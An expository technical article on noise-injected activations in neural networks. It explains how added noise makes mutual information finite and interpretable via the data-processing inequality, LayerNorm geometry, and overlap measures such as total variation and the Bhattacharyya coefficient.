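# Noise-Injected Representations: Distribution Overlap, the Data-Processing Inequality and Information Flow in Neural Networks

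## Activations, information and noisy channels

A noise-injected representation is an internal state of a neural network plus random noise. A network computes its output in stages, and at each stage it represents the input as a vector of numbers, called the activation. Two inputs produce two activations, and adding noise lets researchers define exactly when the rest of the network must treat those inputs alike, which is otherwise hard to do.

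The distance between two activations doesn't determine how differently the rest of the network treats them, because a later layer can magnify a tiny difference or ignore a large one. For example, if activations have two coordinates and the next layer multiplies the first by 1,000 and the second by zero, then (0, 0) and (0.001, 0) end up one unit apart, while (0, 0) and (0, 50) become identical. Murphy (2026) starts from this problem in *Tracing Distinguishability Through Transformer Processing with Stochastic LayerNorm*, pointing out that many methods for interpreting networks rely on distances that nothing in the network's training ties to its behaviour.

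Distance would be enough if there were a known limit on how much the later layers can magnify. The standard form of such a limit is a Lipschitz bound. A function f has Lipschitz bound K if, for every pair of inputs,

‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ K · ‖x₁ − x₂‖.

With a small K, nearby activations must lead to nearby outputs. Small bounds are hard to get for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Self-attention, one of their main components, has no finite bound over all possible inputs, and *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) explains that the known bounds all restrict the inputs to a limited region. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025), Newhouse, Hess and colleagues modified the architecture and held a bound in place throughout training. This worked fairly well on small image classifiers. Two networks with the same accuracy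 of about 45% had bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8, and the one with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy when the researchers altered the images to fool it. Enforcing a small bound reduced accuracy much more on a transformer with 145 million parameters. With a bound below 10, the model reached 21% validation accuracy on internet text, against 39.4% for an ordinary baseline. To match the baseline, the researchers had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴.

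A guarantee that two outputs will differ by at most 10²⁶⁴ times the distance between their inputs rules out nothing in practice. Newhouse and colleagues got this worst-case figure by combining the bounds of the separate components, but the model's activations were far smaller than such a bound might suggest. On one batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation entry was 160, compared with 148,480 for the baseline. Real networks may stay well within their bounds, but when the bounds are this loose, the distance between two inputs gives no useful guarantee about the distance between their outputs.

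Suppose the network adds a random number from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 to every coordinate, and the next layer receives only the noisy result. Each activation is now a probability distribution over possible values instead of a single point. The distributions around (0, 0) and (0.001, 0) overlap almost completely. An ideal observer who saw one noisy value and had to say which of these two equally likely activations it came from would be right about 50.02% of the time. The layer that multiplies by 1,000 doesn't help, because it multiplies the noise by 1,000 as well. Later layers must therefore treat the two inputs almost alike. The distributions around (0, 0) and (0, 50) hardly overlap, so later layers can use the difference between those inputs, but they aren't guaranteed to.

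However, Murphy points out that if the scale of a network's activations is unconstrained, the network can push them so far apart that noise with a standard deviation of 1 becomes negligible. The scale must therefore be fixed or penalized. Transformers already contain a component that fixes it.

### Layers, streams and LayerNorm

In a plain layered network, each layer multiplies the incoming activation by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. A stack of such layers is called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Once training has set the weights, an ordinary network is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same activation. In a plain stack, each layer's activation is the only input to the next layer.

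*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the description of transformers that most interpretability researchers now use. A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. Each token position then has its own running vector, called the residual stream. Layers add to this vector rather than replacing it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and everything earlier layers have added. The vector has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model on which Murphy runs experiments, uses 768 numbers per position.

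Attention blocks alternate with MLP blocks. An attention block moves information between positions through several heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head uses learned matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V to compute a query W_Q x, a key W_K x and a value W_V x from the stream x. It takes the dot product of each position's query with the keys of the positions available to it (in a text generator, that position and the earlier ones) and turns the results into positive weights that sum to one. The head averages the values using these weights, multiplies the average by another matrix and adds the result to the stream at the query's position. Heads are often only 64 or 128 dimensions wide, so each works with a small part of what the stream contains. An MLP block handles each position separately. It passes the stream through a small MLP and adds the result back. After the last block, a final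 matrix turns the stream into scores for the possible next tokens.

Vision transformers work the same way, with pieces of an image in place of words. ViT-S, the other model in Murphy's experiments, divides a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 by 16, each with a stream of 384 numbers. One additional stream, CLS, starts out the same for every image and gathers the information the model uses for its prediction.

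Blocks do not usually take in the raw stream. In most current designs, which go by the name pre-norm, a normalization step comes first, and the point where a block takes in the stream through that step is a read. (The original transformer normalized after each addition to the stream, an arrangement known as post-norm.) The classic normalization step is LayerNorm. It computes the mean m and the standard deviation s of the d numbers in the vector x, and returns

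n(x) = (x − m) / s,

then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned shift. *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) gives the geometry. Subtracting the mean projects the vector onto the plane of vectors whose coordinates sum to zero, and dividing by s stretches or shrinks it to a length of exactly √d. Every normalized vector therefore lies on a sphere of radius √d, a sphere of d − 2 dimensions because the projection used up one. For GPT-2 small the radius is about 27.7.

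With three numbers, the sphere is a circle of radius √3. The vector (1, 2, 3) has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.82, so LayerNorm maps it to (−1.22, 0, 1.22), ignoring the tiny constant that real code adds to avoid division by zero. It maps (10, 20, 30), nearly 34 units away, to the same point. But (0.01, 0, −0.01) and (−0.01, 0, 0.01), which are about 0.03 apart, end up on opposite sides of the circle, 3.46 apart. Raw distance is therefore a poor guide, since a routine component of the transformer can merge distant vectors and separate close ones.

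*Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) shows that unequal learned gains deform the sphere into an ellipsoid, so the spherical geometry holds only before the gain is applied. The paper also notes that RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean, has replaced LayerNorm as the standard choice. RMSNorm also puts vectors on a sphere of radius √d before its gain, but this sphere has one more dimension than LayerNorm's. With either method, the network can't reduce the effect of noise added between the normalization and the gain by making its activations larger.

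### Measuring what gets through

*A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) extended earlier work on telecommunication to include the effect of noise. The quantities below all come from that theory or from later work based on it.

Entropy measures how uncertain a random variable is. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x).

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2 and in nats when it is natural. One nat is about 1.44 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits because its outcome is easier to guess.

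The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)].

The KL divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. For the 90/10 coin against a fair one, it is 0.9 log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 log₂ 0.2, or 0.53 bit. For the fair coin against the 90/10 one, it is 0.74 bit. Because the value depends on the order, the KL divergence isn't a distance in the ordinary sense.

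A channel is a rule that gives a probability distribution p(y|x) over outputs y for each input x. The textbook example is the binary symmetric channel, which MacKay's *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* introduces as a faulty disk drive that stores each bit correctly with probability 1 − f and flips it with probability f. A layer that adds Gaussian noise to its activation is a channel in this sense, with vectors in place of bits. Elhage and colleagues also describe the residual stream as a communication channel, but they mean a shared line that the layers write to and read from, which has no noise in an unmodified transformer.

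Mutual information is the average amount that one variable reveals about another. There are two useful ways to write it:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = D(P_XY ‖ P_X P_Y).

In the first form, H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about the output that remains once the input is known, which is due to noise. The second form is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of X and Y and the one they would have if they were independent. For example, if a fair bit passes through a channel that flips it 10% of the time, the output is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Given the input, the output matches it with probability 0.9, so H(Y|X) is 0.47 bit. The mutual information is therefore about 0.53 bit. It falls to zero if the channel flips the bit half the time.

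The result depends on the inputs as well as on the channel. If the incoming bit is a 1 in 90% of cases, the same channel with the same 10% of flips passes only 0.21 bit, because there was less to learn about the input. In a network, mutual information likewise always depends on the collection of inputs, and the noise alone determines only an upper limit.

Activations are continuous, and for continuous variables the sum in the entropy formula becomes an integral over a density p:

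h(X) = −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx.

Unlike discrete entropy, differential entropy can be negative and depends on the units of measurement. For a variable distributed uniformly over an interval of length a, it equals log a, so an interval of length one half gives −1 bit, and switching from metres to centimetres changes the value. A single value therefore means little on its own, but the difference between two is meaningful because the units cancel. Mutual information is such a difference: I(X;Y) = h(Y) − h(Y|X).

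A position spread evenly around the LayerNorm circle, which has radius √3, has a differential entropy equal to the logarithm of the circumference, 3.44 bits. No other distribution on the circle has more. Suppose noise smears each activation evenly over a quarter of the circle. Given the activation, the entropy of the noisy position is the logarithm of a quarter of the circumference, 1.44 bits. The noisy position can then carry at most 3.44 − 1.44 = 2 bits about the activation, the same amount as learning which quarter of the circle something lies in. Murphy uses the same argument on the full sphere, with surface area in place of circumference, to bound how much information each noisy read can pass.

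What remains is to string channels together. Three variables form a Markov chain, X → Y → Z, when Z depends on X only through Y, so that their joint probability factors as

p(x, y, z) = p(x) p(y|x) p(z|y).

In *Lecture 4*, Xie gives the example of a bit sent through two noisy channels in a row. If each channel flips the bit 10% of the time, the final bit is wrong when exactly one channel flips it, which happens 18% of the time. The first channel preserves 0.53 bit of information about the original, and 0.32 bit remains after the second.

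By the data-processing inequality (DPI), no processing of Y, random or deterministic, can yield more information about X than Y already contains: I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y) for every Markov chain X → Y → Z. Information theorists use it to prove that something is impossible, as *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (2015) notes, and it has the same use here. Suppose a fair coin flip chooses between the two activations that lay a thousandth apart, and we add noise of standard deviation 1. The noisy activation then contains less than a millionth of a bit about the result of the flip. The later layers can't recover more than that, whatever their weights, unless information about the input reaches them by another route.

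## Why mutual information needs noise in a deterministic network

The data-processing inequality (DPI) limits what later layers can recover, but this limit is useful only if the information at some earlier point is small. That is usually not the case in a network without noise. With continuous inputs, the mutual information between the input and an activation is generally infinite, and with discrete inputs, it is normally the same in every layer and for nearly any weights, trained or random.

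### Infinite or constant

A simple example is a network with one weight w, an input X spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an activation T = wX. When w = 1, we can divide the range of T into equal bins and record only which bin T falls in. Binning is a form of processing, so by the DPI the bin can't carry more information about X than T does. But X determines the bin, so the information the bin carries about X equals the bin's entropy. Ten bins give 3.3 bits, a thousand give 10 and a million give 20. Since the bins can be as narrow as we like, I(X;T) is infinite. The same argument works for w = 0.001, with bins a thousand times narrower. The information is finite only when w = 0, where it is zero.

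The formula I(X;T) = h(T) − h(T|X) also gives infinite mutual information. Once we know X, the activation T is a single point. A uniform distribution over an interval of length a has entropy log a, which goes to minus infinity as the interval shrinks to a point. So h(T|X) is minus infinity, and subtracting it from a finite h(T) gives infinity.

Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proved that I(X;T) is infinite for almost every choice of weights in a deterministic network of any depth. The exceptions take up zero volume in the space of possible weights. They were examining proposals to train networks by keeping I(X;T) small, and an objective that is infinite almost everywhere can't guide training. Their theorem requires at least part of the input's distribution to have a density that is continuous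 on some closed and bounded region. The activation function must either have a continuous, always positive derivative, as tanh and the sigmoid do, or change distances by no more than a fixed factor in either direction, as leaky ReLU does. Amjad and Geiger credit Saxe and colleagues with an earlier version, which assumed that the activations themselves have a density. That assumption fails if a layer is wider than the input, because the activations then lie on a lower-dimensional surface within the layer's space.

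The theorem does not always apply to the ordinary ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. With X between 0 and 1, a neuron that computes max(0, X − 2) always outputs zero and carries no information. A step function that outputs 1 above one half and 0 below it carries exactly 1 bit. But max(0, X − 0.5) maps half of all inputs to zero and still carries infinite information, because the exact value of any input in the other half can be recovered from the output. For the information to be finite, the activation must have no continuous part left.

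For discrete inputs, H(T|X) is zero because X determines T, so I(X;T) = H(T). If no two inputs share an activation, H(T) equals H(X), which doesn't depend on the weights. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a small, much-studied network with 4,096 equally likely inputs, where I(X;T) is always 12 bits, or 8.3 nats. Amjad and Geiger point out that changing the weights alters I(X;T) only when two inputs merge or separate, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Measuring information about the correct label Y doesn't help either. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) notes that with discrete inputs and one-to-one layers, I(Y;T) always equals I(Y;X), so by this measure the last hidden layer of a trained classifier is no more informative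 about the label than the raw pixels.

Goldfeld and colleagues credit these observations to Amjad and Geiger and to Kolchinsky and colleagues. But Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, deal mainly with a different difficulty, which arises when the input determines the label. They say their caveats are unrelated to the problem of infinite information, which they credit to Saxe and colleagues and to Amjad and Geiger. They do recommend, in a footnote, noisy or quantized activations wherever the information would otherwise be infinite.

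### Recovering a prompt from hidden states

A language model's inputs are discrete because they are sequences of tokens. Some of the model's components map different inputs to the same output. LayerNorm, for example, sends (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) to the same point. But *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) argues that the model as a whole is almost always injective, meaning that different prompts produce different activations. Its theorem covers text generators with a finite vocabulary and a finite maximum prompt length. If the initial weights are drawn from a distribution with a density, and training takes a finite number of gradient steps with step sizes between 0 and 1, then with probability one every prompt has its own activation at the last token.

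The proof relies on the smoothness of the network's components. Take two prompts and let g(θ) be the squared distance between their last-token activations when the model has weights θ. If the activation function is tanh or GELU, and LayerNorm includes its usual small constant, g is real-analytic, meaning that it equals a convergent power series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. It's therefore enough to find one setting of the weights that separates the prompts, and Nikolaou and colleagues construct one. If the prompts differ at the last token, they reduce the network to its embeddings. If the prompts differ only earlier, they make one attention head put almost all its attention on the first mismatch. Random initial weights then have zero probability of making g zero. Training doesn't change this conclusion, because a gradient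 step can't map a region with volume into a set with none.

One can still build a collision by hand, for instance by giving two tokens identical embeddings. The researchers looked for accidental collisions in six language models, using 100,000 prompts from four collections of text and code, or about 5 billion pairs. They counted a distance below 10⁻⁶ as a collision and found none. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. For GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, they then took the ten prompts with the closest activations and added every possible next token to each. They found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model.

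They also wrote an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the prompt from the hidden states of one layer. The state at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it, so SIPIT can recover the tokens in order. It tries tokens in the first position until one reproduces the observed state, then keeps that token and repeats the search at the next position. A prompt of T tokens from a vocabulary of size V takes at most T × V trials, and using gradients to choose which tokens to try usually finds the right one much sooner. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds per prompt, compared with 3,890 seconds when it tried tokens in random order.

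*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) independently tested the released code on GPT-2, and the code recovered all 100 prompts exactly. The paper's own method, which chooses a token only after a continuous search finishes, recovered 66.9% of prompts in its standard setting and 97.5% when it checked more candidates. Most of its errors were common function words.

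SIPIT needs the states at every position, though, while the theorem covers only the state at the last position. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from that single vector to future work.

A map can also be one-to-one whether its states are easy or hard for a later layer to tell apart. Two states 0.001 apart count as fully distinct in the mutual information. If the network added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every coordinate, an ideal observer would guess correctly between them only about 52% of the time. SIPIT's guarantee covers imperfect states only if the error at each position is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates.

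### What finite precision does to the claim

The injectivity theorem is about real numbers, but computers store rounded ones. It allows exceptions on a set of weights with zero volume, and the weights that a computer can represent form such a set because there are finitely many of them. The theorem therefore can't rule out a collision for any particular choice of stored weights.

Von Strauss (2025) gives the fullest reply in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*. He extends the theorem to every layer but describes it as an idealization in which parameters vary continuously. The proof does not cover clipping or low-precision training updates, and he calls injectivity under those conditions an open problem.

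For long prompts, counting shows that rounding must cause collisions. GPT-2 Small accepts up to 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, so specifying a full-length prompt takes about 16,000 bits. The last-token state has 768 numbers, which hold 24,576 bits at 32-bit precision, enough for every prompt to have its own state. They hold only 12,288 bits at 16-bit precision, so some prompts must share a state. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers per state, but even at 32 bits, there are more possible prompts than states once prompts exceed about 7,700 tokens, far below the length it accepts. The prompts that collide may all be gibberish, as nearly all token sequences are, so tests on ordinary text could miss them.

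When von Strauss rounded the activations of Llama-3 and Qwen models, he found no collisions in his samples at 8 bits and a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights instead and found no collisions even at 4 bits, but rounding the weights doesn't by itself round the activations. They also report that quantization more than doubled the smallest distance between prompts, but their 4-bit figures show this for only one of three models. In the other two, the distance rose from 1.27 to 2.28 (Llama-3.1-8B) and from 1.14 to 1.75 (Mistral-7B). Raw distances are also hard to interpret. Von Strauss found that they grow with depth because the activation vectors get longer, and that after rescaling they stay roughly the same from layer to layer.

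*How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) gives a general version of the counting argument. Suppose a transformer has precision ε and its input embeddings lie within a radius r. With a prompt of m vectors of d numbers each, it can then produce at most

(1 + 2r/ε)^(dm)

distinct output sequences. Taking the logarithm gives a finite limit in bits. For a given size of prompt, the limit depends only on the ratio of r to ε, so doubling the radius has the same effect as halving the rounding error. Ordinary hardware precision therefore removes the infinity, but it doesn't make the mutual information useful. As long as collisions are rare, the value stays at or very near the entropy of the input, whatever the network has learned.

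### How noise makes the information finite

Now let the network add noise Z, independent of the input, so that the next layer receives T = f(X) + Z. Once we know that X = x, the only uncertainty left in T comes from Z, because f(x) is a fixed vector and shifting a distribution doesn't change its entropy. So h(T|X) = h(Z), and

I(X;T) = h(f(X) + Z) − h(Z).

If Z is Gaussian with variance σ² in each of d coordinates, h(Z) = (d/2) ln(2πeσ²) nats, which is finite, whereas without noise this term was minus infinity. The first term is also finite if f(X) has finite variance.

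With noise, the mutual information depends on the weights. If X has a normal distribution with variance 1 and the network computes wX + Z with σ = 1, the mutual information is half a bit for w = 1 and less than a millionth of a bit for w = 0.001. Without noise, it would be infinite for both weights.

To find the most that a noisy activation can carry, suppose that f(X) has an average squared size of at most P per coordinate. The noise is independent and averages zero, so the average squared size of T is at most P + σ². A Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given variance, and with a fixed total to share out, the entropy is highest when all coordinates are independent and have equal variances. Hence h(T) is at most (d/2) ln(2πe(P + σ²)). Subtracting h(Z) leaves

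I(X;T) ≤ (d/2) ln(1 + P/σ²),

which is the capacity of the Gaussian channel. The activation reaches it only if f(X) is itself Gaussian, with variance P in every coordinate. Eftekhari and Papyan (2025), in *On the Importance of Gaussianizing Representations*, use this as a reason to push activations towards a normal distribution. They add that Gaussian noise is also the most harmful noise of a given variance for a Gaussian signal.

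For 768 coordinates with P = 1, noise with σ = 1 allows at most 384 bits through. Reducing σ to 0.1 raises the limit to about 2,560 bits. The capacity of the last channel still limits the information when earlier layers have also added noise, although h(T|X) then includes the earlier noise and is harder to calculate.

The information is closely related to how well one can estimate the activation from its noisy version. Write the noisy value as Y = √γ · S + N, where S is the exact activation, N is Gaussian noise with variance 1 in each coordinate, and γ is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. Let mmse(γ) be the minimum mean squared error, meaning the average squared error of the best possible estimate of S from Y. Then

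dI/dγ = ½ mmse(γ), with I in nats.

This is the I-MMSE relation, which Eftekhari and Papyan credit to Guo and colleagues (2005). It follows from raising γ by a tiny amount δ. Observing S at strength γ + δ is as informative as observing it at strength γ and then again at strength δ with fresh noise, because the right weighted average of the two observations is equivalent to a single one at strength γ + δ. If S has variance V remaining after the first observation, the second adds about ½ ln(1 + δV) ≈ ½ δV nats. On average, V is mmse(γ).

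Adding up these small gains from γ = 0 gives the total information and explains the two results for networks without noise. If S is Gaussian with variance 1, the error is 1/(1 + γ) and the total is ½ ln(1 + γ), which grows without bound as the noise fades. If S takes only finitely many values, the error drops so fast once those values are clearly separated that the total levels off at the entropy of S.

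Eftekhari and Papyan suggest applying the relation by adding noise at a layer and measuring how far later activations move from their noiseless values, as a proxy for the information passing between layers. This distance is only an indirect guide, because the relation concerns the best possible estimate of the original signal, and there is no particular reason to expect later layers to compute that estimate.

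### Limiting the scale of activations

The capacity formula depends on P and σ² only through their ratio. If a network multiplies all its activations by 100 and divides the next layer's weights by 100, the deterministic part of the computation is unchanged, but the noise is 100 times smaller relative to the activations. Once the activations are large compared with the noise, doubling their scale adds about one bit of capacity per coordinate. Whenever noise makes predictions worse, training tends to spread the activations out, and the noise itself doesn't limit how far they spread.

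Goldfeld and colleagues saw this in a small network with Gaussian noise after every hidden layer. With ReLU units, whose outputs have no upper limit, the noisy activations moved apart along the positive axes "without bound". Constraining the weight matrices limited this growth. With tanh units, every coordinate stays between −1 and 1 before the noise is added, so P can't exceed 1.

A penalty on large activations or a normalization step just before the noise can also work, but their effects differ somewhat. A limit on the average squared size still lets a network put a few rare inputs very far from zero. For example, with an average limit of 1 in a single coordinate, an input that occurs once in a thousand cases can be more than 31 units from zero if the others stay close to zero. LayerNorm gives every vector the same length before applying the learned gain, so at that point no input can be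 farther out than the rest.

### Noise inside and outside the forward pass

In all these calculations, later layers receive only the noisy value, so this "working noise" is part of the network's computation. Researchers can also add "measurement noise" to a copy of an activation, only to get a finite value for the mutual information, while later layers still receive the exact value. Measurement noise can give very different results.

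Suppose an activation is a fair bit, 0 or 1, and the next layer multiplies it by 10. To measure the information in each layer, a researcher adds separate Gaussian noise with σ = 1 to that layer's values. At the first layer, the noisy distributions around 0 and 1 overlap heavily, and the measured information is about 0.16 bit. At the second layer, the distributions around 0 and 10 barely overlap, and the measured information is nearly 1 bit. Multiplying by 10 seems to have created information, which would violate the DPI.

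The theorem is safe, because the two measurements don't form a Markov chain. The first is T₁ = X + Z₁ and the second is T₂ = 10X + Z₂. The second comes from the exact bit and contains no trace of Z₁, so the only limit on it is the full bit in the exact activation. If the noise were working noise, the second layer would receive X + Z₁ and the result would be

T₂ = 10(X + Z₁) + Z₂ = 10X + 10Z₁ + Z₂.

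The gap between the two values is still 10, but the total noise now has a standard deviation of about 10.05. The information falls very slightly but is still about 0.16 bit.

Binning can produce the same illusion. If an activation is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the information estimated with bins of width 1 is zero. Multiplying the activation by 10 raises the estimate to 3.3 bits with the same bins. *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning* (2019) describes binning as noise added only in the analysis, and notes that the data-processing inequality between layers then no longer holds. According to *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), several studies of deterministic networks added noise or quantization only to calculate the information. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) treats the result as the mutual information of a different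 model, a binned or noisy version of the original. This quantity is legitimate to calculate but easy to mistake for a property of the original model. The long dispute over whether training compresses information grew partly out of such estimates.

Goldfeld and colleagues avoided the problem by adding noise in the forward pass. Each hidden layer in their networks computes T_ℓ = f_ℓ(T_{ℓ−1}) + Z_ℓ from the noisy output of the layer before, so X → T₁ → T₂ → … is a true Markov chain. Eftekhari and Papyan, by contrast, add noise only during training. Their networks learn to handle noise, but the finished network is deterministic, so its mutual information is degenerate again.

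### Alternatives to noisy activations

Ordinary networks work well without noise, and some researchers would rather not study a noisy substitute. They can instead measure mutual information between different variables. The degeneracy arises because the input determines the activation. The third and eighth tokens of a randomly sampled completion don't determine each other, so their mutual information is finite and informative without added noise. The same can be true of two patches in a generated image. But these quantities don't measure how much of an input reaches a given layer.

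Others accept binning. The usual complaints are that the bin width is arbitrary and that the result mixes up information with geometry, since it falls whenever activations cluster. The defence is that clustering may be worth measuring, because closely packed activations are harder for later layers to use. Differential entropy supports this to some extent. If a layer applies a smooth reversible map g with Jacobian matrix J (the matrix of its partial derivatives), then

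h(g(X)) = h(X) + E[ln |det J|].

A layer that squeezes its inputs together lowers the differential entropy even though it loses no information. Some cutoff in precision is hard to avoid, because without one a difference in the millionth decimal place counts as much as a difference in the first.

A third option is to add noise to the weights. If a layer computes Wx and every weight receives independent Gaussian noise of variance σ², the output gains noise of variance σ²‖x‖² in each coordinate. The noise grows in proportion to the incoming activations, so scaling them up no longer raises the signal-to-noise ratio, although scaling up W still does. The mutual information is finite only if the weight noise stays unknown, because the layer is deterministic given the exact noisy weights. One must also choose which weights to average over. A broad distribution, such as the Bayesian posterior over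 all weights that fit the data, includes many networks that solve the task in other ways, and averaging over them may erase the mechanism one wanted to study. A narrow distribution around the trained weights stays closer to the original network, but it may still not preserve a particular feature, and one must again choose its width.

One can also use measures of information other than Shannon's. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object, needs no probability distribution, but no algorithm can compute it for every object. Usable information counts only what a limited class of decoders can extract, so its definition depends on the choice of decoders.

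These approaches suit different questions. The noise has to be in the forward pass, where later layers can't bypass it, to guarantee that no later layer can respond very differently to two inputs, whatever its weights.

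## Overlap between the distributions of two noisy activations

Mutual information describes a whole collection of inputs. To find out how differently later layers can respond to two particular inputs, we have to compare the distributions of the noisy activation for those inputs. Let p be its density for the first input and q its density for the second. Statisticians have several measures of the overlap between p and q, which differ in how easy they are to interpret and to calculate.

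### Total variation and the best possible guess

Total variation (TV) is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any one event:

TV(p, q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A = ½ ∫ |p(y) − q(y)| dy.

The total variation distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no outcomes in common. The two expressions agree because the event with the largest difference in probability is the set of values where p is greater than q. Gibbs and Su (2002) point out in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* that some authors leave out the factor of one half, so their values run from 0 to 2.

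Suppose a fair coin flip decides which input the network receives, and an ideal observer sees the noisy activation and has to name the input. The best strategy is to name the input that makes the observed value more likely. This guess is wrong with probability ½ ∫ min(p, q) dy. Since min(a, b) = (a + b)/2 − |a − b|/2, the integral of min(p, q) is 1 − TV, and the guess is right with probability

(1 + TV)/2.

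If two inputs are equally likely, the best possible observer can identify which one produced a noisy activation with probability (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the two activation distributions. With a TV of 0.1, that observer is right only 55% of the time. Nielsen (2014) proves the formula in *Generalized Bhattacharyya and Chernoff upper bounds on Bayes error using quasi-arithmetic means*, along with a version for inputs that aren't equally likely.

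TV also limits how much the average of any quantity between 0 and 1 that the later layers compute from the noisy activation, such as the probability a language model gives to a particular next word, can differ between the two inputs. The difference in the means over the noise is at most TV. This is because we can draw the two noisy activations jointly, each with its correct distribution, so that they are equal with probability 1 − TV, a fact that Gibbs and Su include in their survey. If TV is 0.05, the later layers receive the same value in 95% of paired runs, and in the other 5% the quantity can differ by at most 1. So the average probability of the word can differ by at most 5 percentage points, whatever the later weights are.

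This limit applies only if the later layers get all their information about the input from the noisy activation. It applies to averages, so two individual runs can still give very different outputs if they draw different noise. The limit grows in proportion to the range of the quantity being averaged, and if that quantity is unbounded, such as a raw score, TV alone gives no bound on the mean.

### The Bhattacharyya coefficient

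TV is easy to interpret but often hard to calculate in many dimensions, because we have to work out where p is greater than q and integrate over that region. The Bhattacharyya coefficient (BC) avoids this problem:

BC(p, q) = ∫ √(p(y) q(y)) dy.

The Bhattacharyya coefficient (BC) is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for disjoint ones. If the noise is independent in each coordinate, the density of the whole vector is a product of one-dimensional densities, and so is its square root. The BC of the vector is therefore the product of the BCs of its coordinates, while total variation (TV) has no such product rule.

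Two other measures are simple functions of BC. The squared Hellinger distance is

H² = 1 − BC = ½ ∫ (√p(y) − √q(y))² dy.

Its square root, H, is a distance in the ordinary sense, so going from one distribution to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. H is therefore useful for methods that need a true distance, such as some kinds of clustering. Murphy uses the definition above, while Gibbs and Su omit the factor of one half, so their distance has a maximum of √2.

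The Bhattacharyya distance is −ln BC, which ranges from 0 to infinity. It is convenient for vectors with many independent coordinates, because the coordinates' BCs multiply and so their distances add. It isn't a true distance, because it can violate the triangle inequality.

BC has no direct meaning as a probability, but it limits TV from both sides:

1 − BC ≤ TV ≤ √(1 − BC²).

The lower limit holds because the smaller of two positive numbers is at most the square root of their product, so 1 − TV, the integral of min(p, q), is at most BC. The upper limit follows from writing |p − q| as |√p − √q| · (√p + √q) and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The integrals of the two squared factors are 2 − 2BC and 2 + 2BC, so TV is at most ½√((2 − 2BC)(2 + 2BC)) = √(1 − BC²). *A New Family of Bounded Divergence Measures and Application to Signal Detection* (2012) credits these limits, stated as bounds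 on the error of the best guess, to a 1967 paper by Kailath.

The limits can be far apart. With a BC of 0.9, TV can be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.44, and the best guess is right between 55% and 72% of the time. If one input gives three outcomes with probabilities 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and the other gives them with probabilities 0.9, 0 and 0.1, BC is 0.9 and TV is 0.1. If there are only two outcomes, with probabilities 0.72 and 0.28 for one input and 0.28 and 0.72 for the other, BC is still about 0.9 but TV is 0.44. These examples reach both ends of the range, so no formula that uses BC alone can narrow it. *Empirically Estimable Classification Bounds Based on a New Divergence Measure* (2014) gets tighter limits by replacing BC in the lower limit and BC² in the upper one with ∫ 2pq/(p + q) dy.

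If one input is much more common than the other, an observer can do well by always naming the common one. *Thermodynamics of classifiers* (2026) gives a lower limit on the error for this case. If the inputs have probabilities π₀ and π₁, the error is at least

½ − ½ √(1 − 4π₀π₁BC²).

If two inputs have probabilities of 90% and 10% and their noisy activations have a Bhattacharyya coefficient (BC) of 0.9, the error in guessing the input from the activation is at least 7.9%. Always guessing the more likely input gives an error of 10%, so using the activation lowers the error by at most 2.1 percentage points.

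### Two Gaussians

With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate, p and q have the same shape and differ only in their centres, the two exact activations. Let δ be the distance between them. Only the direction along the line joining the centres matters, because the noise in every other direction is the same for both inputs. If the centres are at 0 and δ on this line, multiplying the densities and taking the square root gives

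√(p(y) q(y)) = exp(−δ²/8σ²) × (a Gaussian density centred on δ/2).

The Gaussian density integrates to 1, which leaves

BC = exp(−δ²/8σ²).

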